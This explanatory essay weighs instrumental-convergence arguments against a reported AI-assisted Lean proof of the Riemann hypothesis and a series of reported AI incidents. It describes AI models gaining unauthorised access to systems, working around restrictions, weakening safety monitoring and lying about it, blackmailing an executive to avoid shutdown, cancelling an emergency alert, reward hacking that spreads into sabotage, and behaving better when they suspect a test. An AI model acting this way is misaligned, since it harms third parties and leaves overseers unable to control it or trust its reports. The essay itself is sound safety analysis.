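Long before anyone trained a language model, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, might consume Earth to build supercomputers that could search for proofs more efficiently. In a later version, Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", material that does nothing but compute, and exterminates humanity in the process. Bostrom told a similar story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

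On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had discovered with Claude. Their work on it did not harm Earth. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it.

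### Why the AI didn't need the solar system

The proof refutes a crude reading of Minsky's example, that any AI clever enough to prove the hypothesis would consume the planet to do it. It is much weaker evidence about instrumental convergence, because Claude's situation was very different from the one in the story.

Claude was helping a person with a finite task. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) credits the result to Alpöge's patient prompting of an unreleased model. Alpöge says he guided the work towards the right approach before Claude "far outpaced" him "near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

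Building more computers first wouldn't have sped up the proof, either. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind it covers 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November, while the robots in Armstrong and Sandberg's design need 31 years to take Mercury apart. If an AI could prove the hypothesis in six weeks, converting a planet first would only have delayed the proof, just as acquiring a fleet of trucks would have delayed the milk for Gallow's superintelligence.

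Bostrom has pointed out that a pure maximiser might not stop even after succeeding, because it could never be certain that it had succeeded. Suppose that after all the checks, there is still a one in a billion chance that the proof contains an error. An agent that cared only about having a correct proof could gain up to a billionth of its utility by building more computers to check it again, so it would build them if it ran no risk. Claude didn't build more computers, so either it isn't that kind of agent or it had no way to act like one.

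People who think AI will never seize resources expected any proof to arrive without incident. People who fear only much more capable agents with open-ended goals expected the same, so a proof that arrived that way does little to settle their disagreement. Mowshowitz titled one section of his article "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You".

Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning about how fast AI is improving. He called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium isn't deadly yet, because weapons need about 90%, but the same process could enrich it further. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the design of better AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s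 most famous problem*, replies that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so an AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky and Williams disagree here about what AI will be able to do, which leaves open what it would want.

Lean offers a little evidence about that. A small program called the kernel checks every Lean proof, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted, since this might be easier than finding a valid proof. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky.

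### Overstepping limits to finish a task

In other settings, AI systems have taken shortcuts that nobody asked for. In the best-known early case, in 2024, OpenAI tested a preview of its o1 model on an exercise called capture the flag. The model had to break into another computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a bug stopped that computer from starting. The model searched the test network and found that a setup mistake gave it access to the software running the exercise. After failing to repair the broken computer, it started a new copy that printed the text. OpenAI said its testing system stayed secure throughout.

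Yudkowsky uses this case in his MIRI essay on the Sun to explain why he doesn't expect easygoing superintelligences. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. This taught it to notice its mistakes, back up and try another route, and the same habits got it past the broken exercise. He compares o1 to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without feeling anything. Somebody could build a version of Stockfish that gave pawns away when it was sure of winning, but it would be no simpler.

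The o1 case is a small-scale example of an instrumental goal. To get the text, the model took control of a machine it was not supposed to access. But it was also doing roughly what the testers had asked, since its task was to break into something.

In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that before their release, some of Anthropic's most powerful models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems outside their tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, all in exercises from the same outside partner. The models were wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic says a misunderstanding with the partner had left the test environment connected.

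To look for more cases, Anthropic ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts. The scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as severe. The rate of four in 481 million doesn't measure how likely a model is to misbehave when it can, because only about 2% of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and many had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

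Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow. The models pursued no goal beyond solving the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and didn't hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. Their belief that they were in a simulation partly excuses them. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked.

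A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder behaviour, which it sorted into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting at data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

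Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal. Fortune reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam.

These tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web, analysing data and filling in forms. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, but people give AI vague instructions every day. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checked its security.

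OpenAI has had similar trouble. Fortune reported that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. According to Information Age, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't find out until September. ABC News covered two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

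This behaviour fits the argument from training for hard tasks. It doesn't require malice, but it also doesn't amount to an open-ended desire for power. Bostrom's thesis would have stronger support if an AI kept collecting computers or money after finishing its task, in case they were useful later.

Such shortcuts also seem to be rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. Monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. But at a rate of 0.01%, a model would still get around restrictions 100,000 times in a billion responses.

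### Blackmail at an invented company

The most alarming results come from experiments. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of email at an invented company. In the main test, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

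| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Models were most likely to act this way when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals, according to The Jerusalem Post. In comparison runs without either trigger, they blackmailed nobody. In another scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an AI killing a person as a means to an end.

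Anthropic acknowledged that the setting was contrived. The researchers had deliberately blocked most harmless ways out, and the affair appeared among only a handful of emails, so a model might well have taken it as a hint about what was supposed to happen next. A real office assistant would have thousands of routine messages to read and someone to ask for help.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has criticised research into AI scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to believe that the animals were talking, so they relied on striking anecdotes and read human thoughts into ambiguous behaviour. One chimpanzee, Nim, turned out to be mostly copying his teachers' signs. The paper calls for proper control conditions and a clear theory of what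 counts as scheming, and warns against describing models as if they had human motives.

Anthropic's comparison runs partly answer this objection by showing that the threat affected the models' behaviour, but they don't show why. An AI might blackmail someone because it has worked out that it can't achieve its goal once it is shut down, or because it was trained on many stories in which threatened machines fight back. Some models resorted to blackmail even when being replaced didn't conflict with their assigned goal. Bostrom's argument gives little reason to expect this, since an agent that wants to survive only to achieve its goal shouldn't mind a successor that will do the same job.

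Anthropic itself now favours the explanation that the models were imitating stories. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer do it. If so, the experiments are weak evidence that intelligent systems reason their way to self-preservation. But an AI that acts out a story about a murderous machine would still be dangerous to the executive in the server room while it does so, and Levin worries about this kind of lapse.

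Anthropic described other problems in a 2026 follow-up, in which agents altered records, hid a code change, or mislabelled a transcript. Some agents seemed to have their own motives, such as protecting another model, that conflicted with the user's instructions. These are also case studies, so they show that the behaviour can happen but not how often it would.

### What training does to goals

Developers can't read an AI's final goals from its code, so researchers infer them from what it does under different kinds of training. One worry is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted. For example, a model might make a program's tests appear to pass without fixing the program.

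IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat, and then did worse things that nobody had trained it to do, hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools.

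The researchers also found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it went on cheating, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared. Apparently, the model had been learning something like "I am the kind of AI that breaks rules", and cheating with permission didn't teach it that. So the goals a system ends up with can depend on how it interprets its training as well as on which actions earn reward. This makes those goals harder to predict, but gives developers more ways to influence them.

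A system might also learn to aim for whatever its grader favours. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers favoured another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

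This is some of the best evidence that training on tasks can push a system away from serving people. But it comes from one run of one model, and safety training might change the result. It also doesn't show whether reward had become the model's final goal. A student who always writes what the examiner likes may care about marks for their own sake, or may just have picked up the habit.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during this kind of training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer has enough computing for 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can help in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000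 kinds of task, it can help in only ten. A habit that helps with every task, such as working out what the grader wants, can help in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

Gaining access and keeping options open would also be general habits, so the same reasoning could apply to them. Developers want systems that can handle many kinds of task, so they have a commercial reason to train in a way that would favour such habits. But care about users' wishes also helps with nearly every task, as long as the grader rewards it. The framework explains how a trait could spread, but it doesn't show that the traits that spread will be dangerous.

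An AI that seeks reward wouldn't necessarily want to spread across the solar system. It might be satisfied with a high score, or it might try to protect the computer that records the score from anyone who could ever interfere with it. Nobody has seen which a much more capable system would do.

### Models that suspect a test

Some results suggest that developers can train a system to be both more capable and less likely to overstep limits. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 was better at finding software bugs than its predecessor. In a deliberately weakened test environment, it used files or passwords from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This counts against the idea that an AI good at hard problems must try to bypass every restriction.

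However, the newer model may have behaved better than usual because it suspected it was being tested. It voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The blackmail experiments show how much this could matter. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. Suppose another model behaved the same way but suspected a test 96% of the time. Testers would then measure:

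rate of blackmail in tests = (0.96 × 6.5%) + (0.04 × 55.1%) ≈ 8.4%

In real use, where nothing suggests a test, the rate could be more than six times as high. This calculation is only an illustration, because the runs in which a model calls the situation real may also differ in other ways.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, the models attacked real computers partly because they had reason to think the computers weren't real. A model that assumes everything is a test may behave well if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, but still act recklessly when it thinks its targets are imaginary.

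Behaviour in ordinary use avoids some of these problems, since nobody has staged it. But it can't show what an AI would do with far more power than anyone has given it. Yudkowsky makes this point about people. A friend may seem to have no interest in ruling the universe, but nobody has ever offered it to him, so his apparent lack of interest is limited evidence of what he would do if someone did.

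His point applies in both directions. Whether an AI gets around a paywall to finish a report doesn't show whether it would seize a power station. We can still learn something from smaller choices, as we do with people. We trust someone with the keys to a shop partly because they gave back the right change, and we would trust them less if they did so only when they thought the owner was watching.
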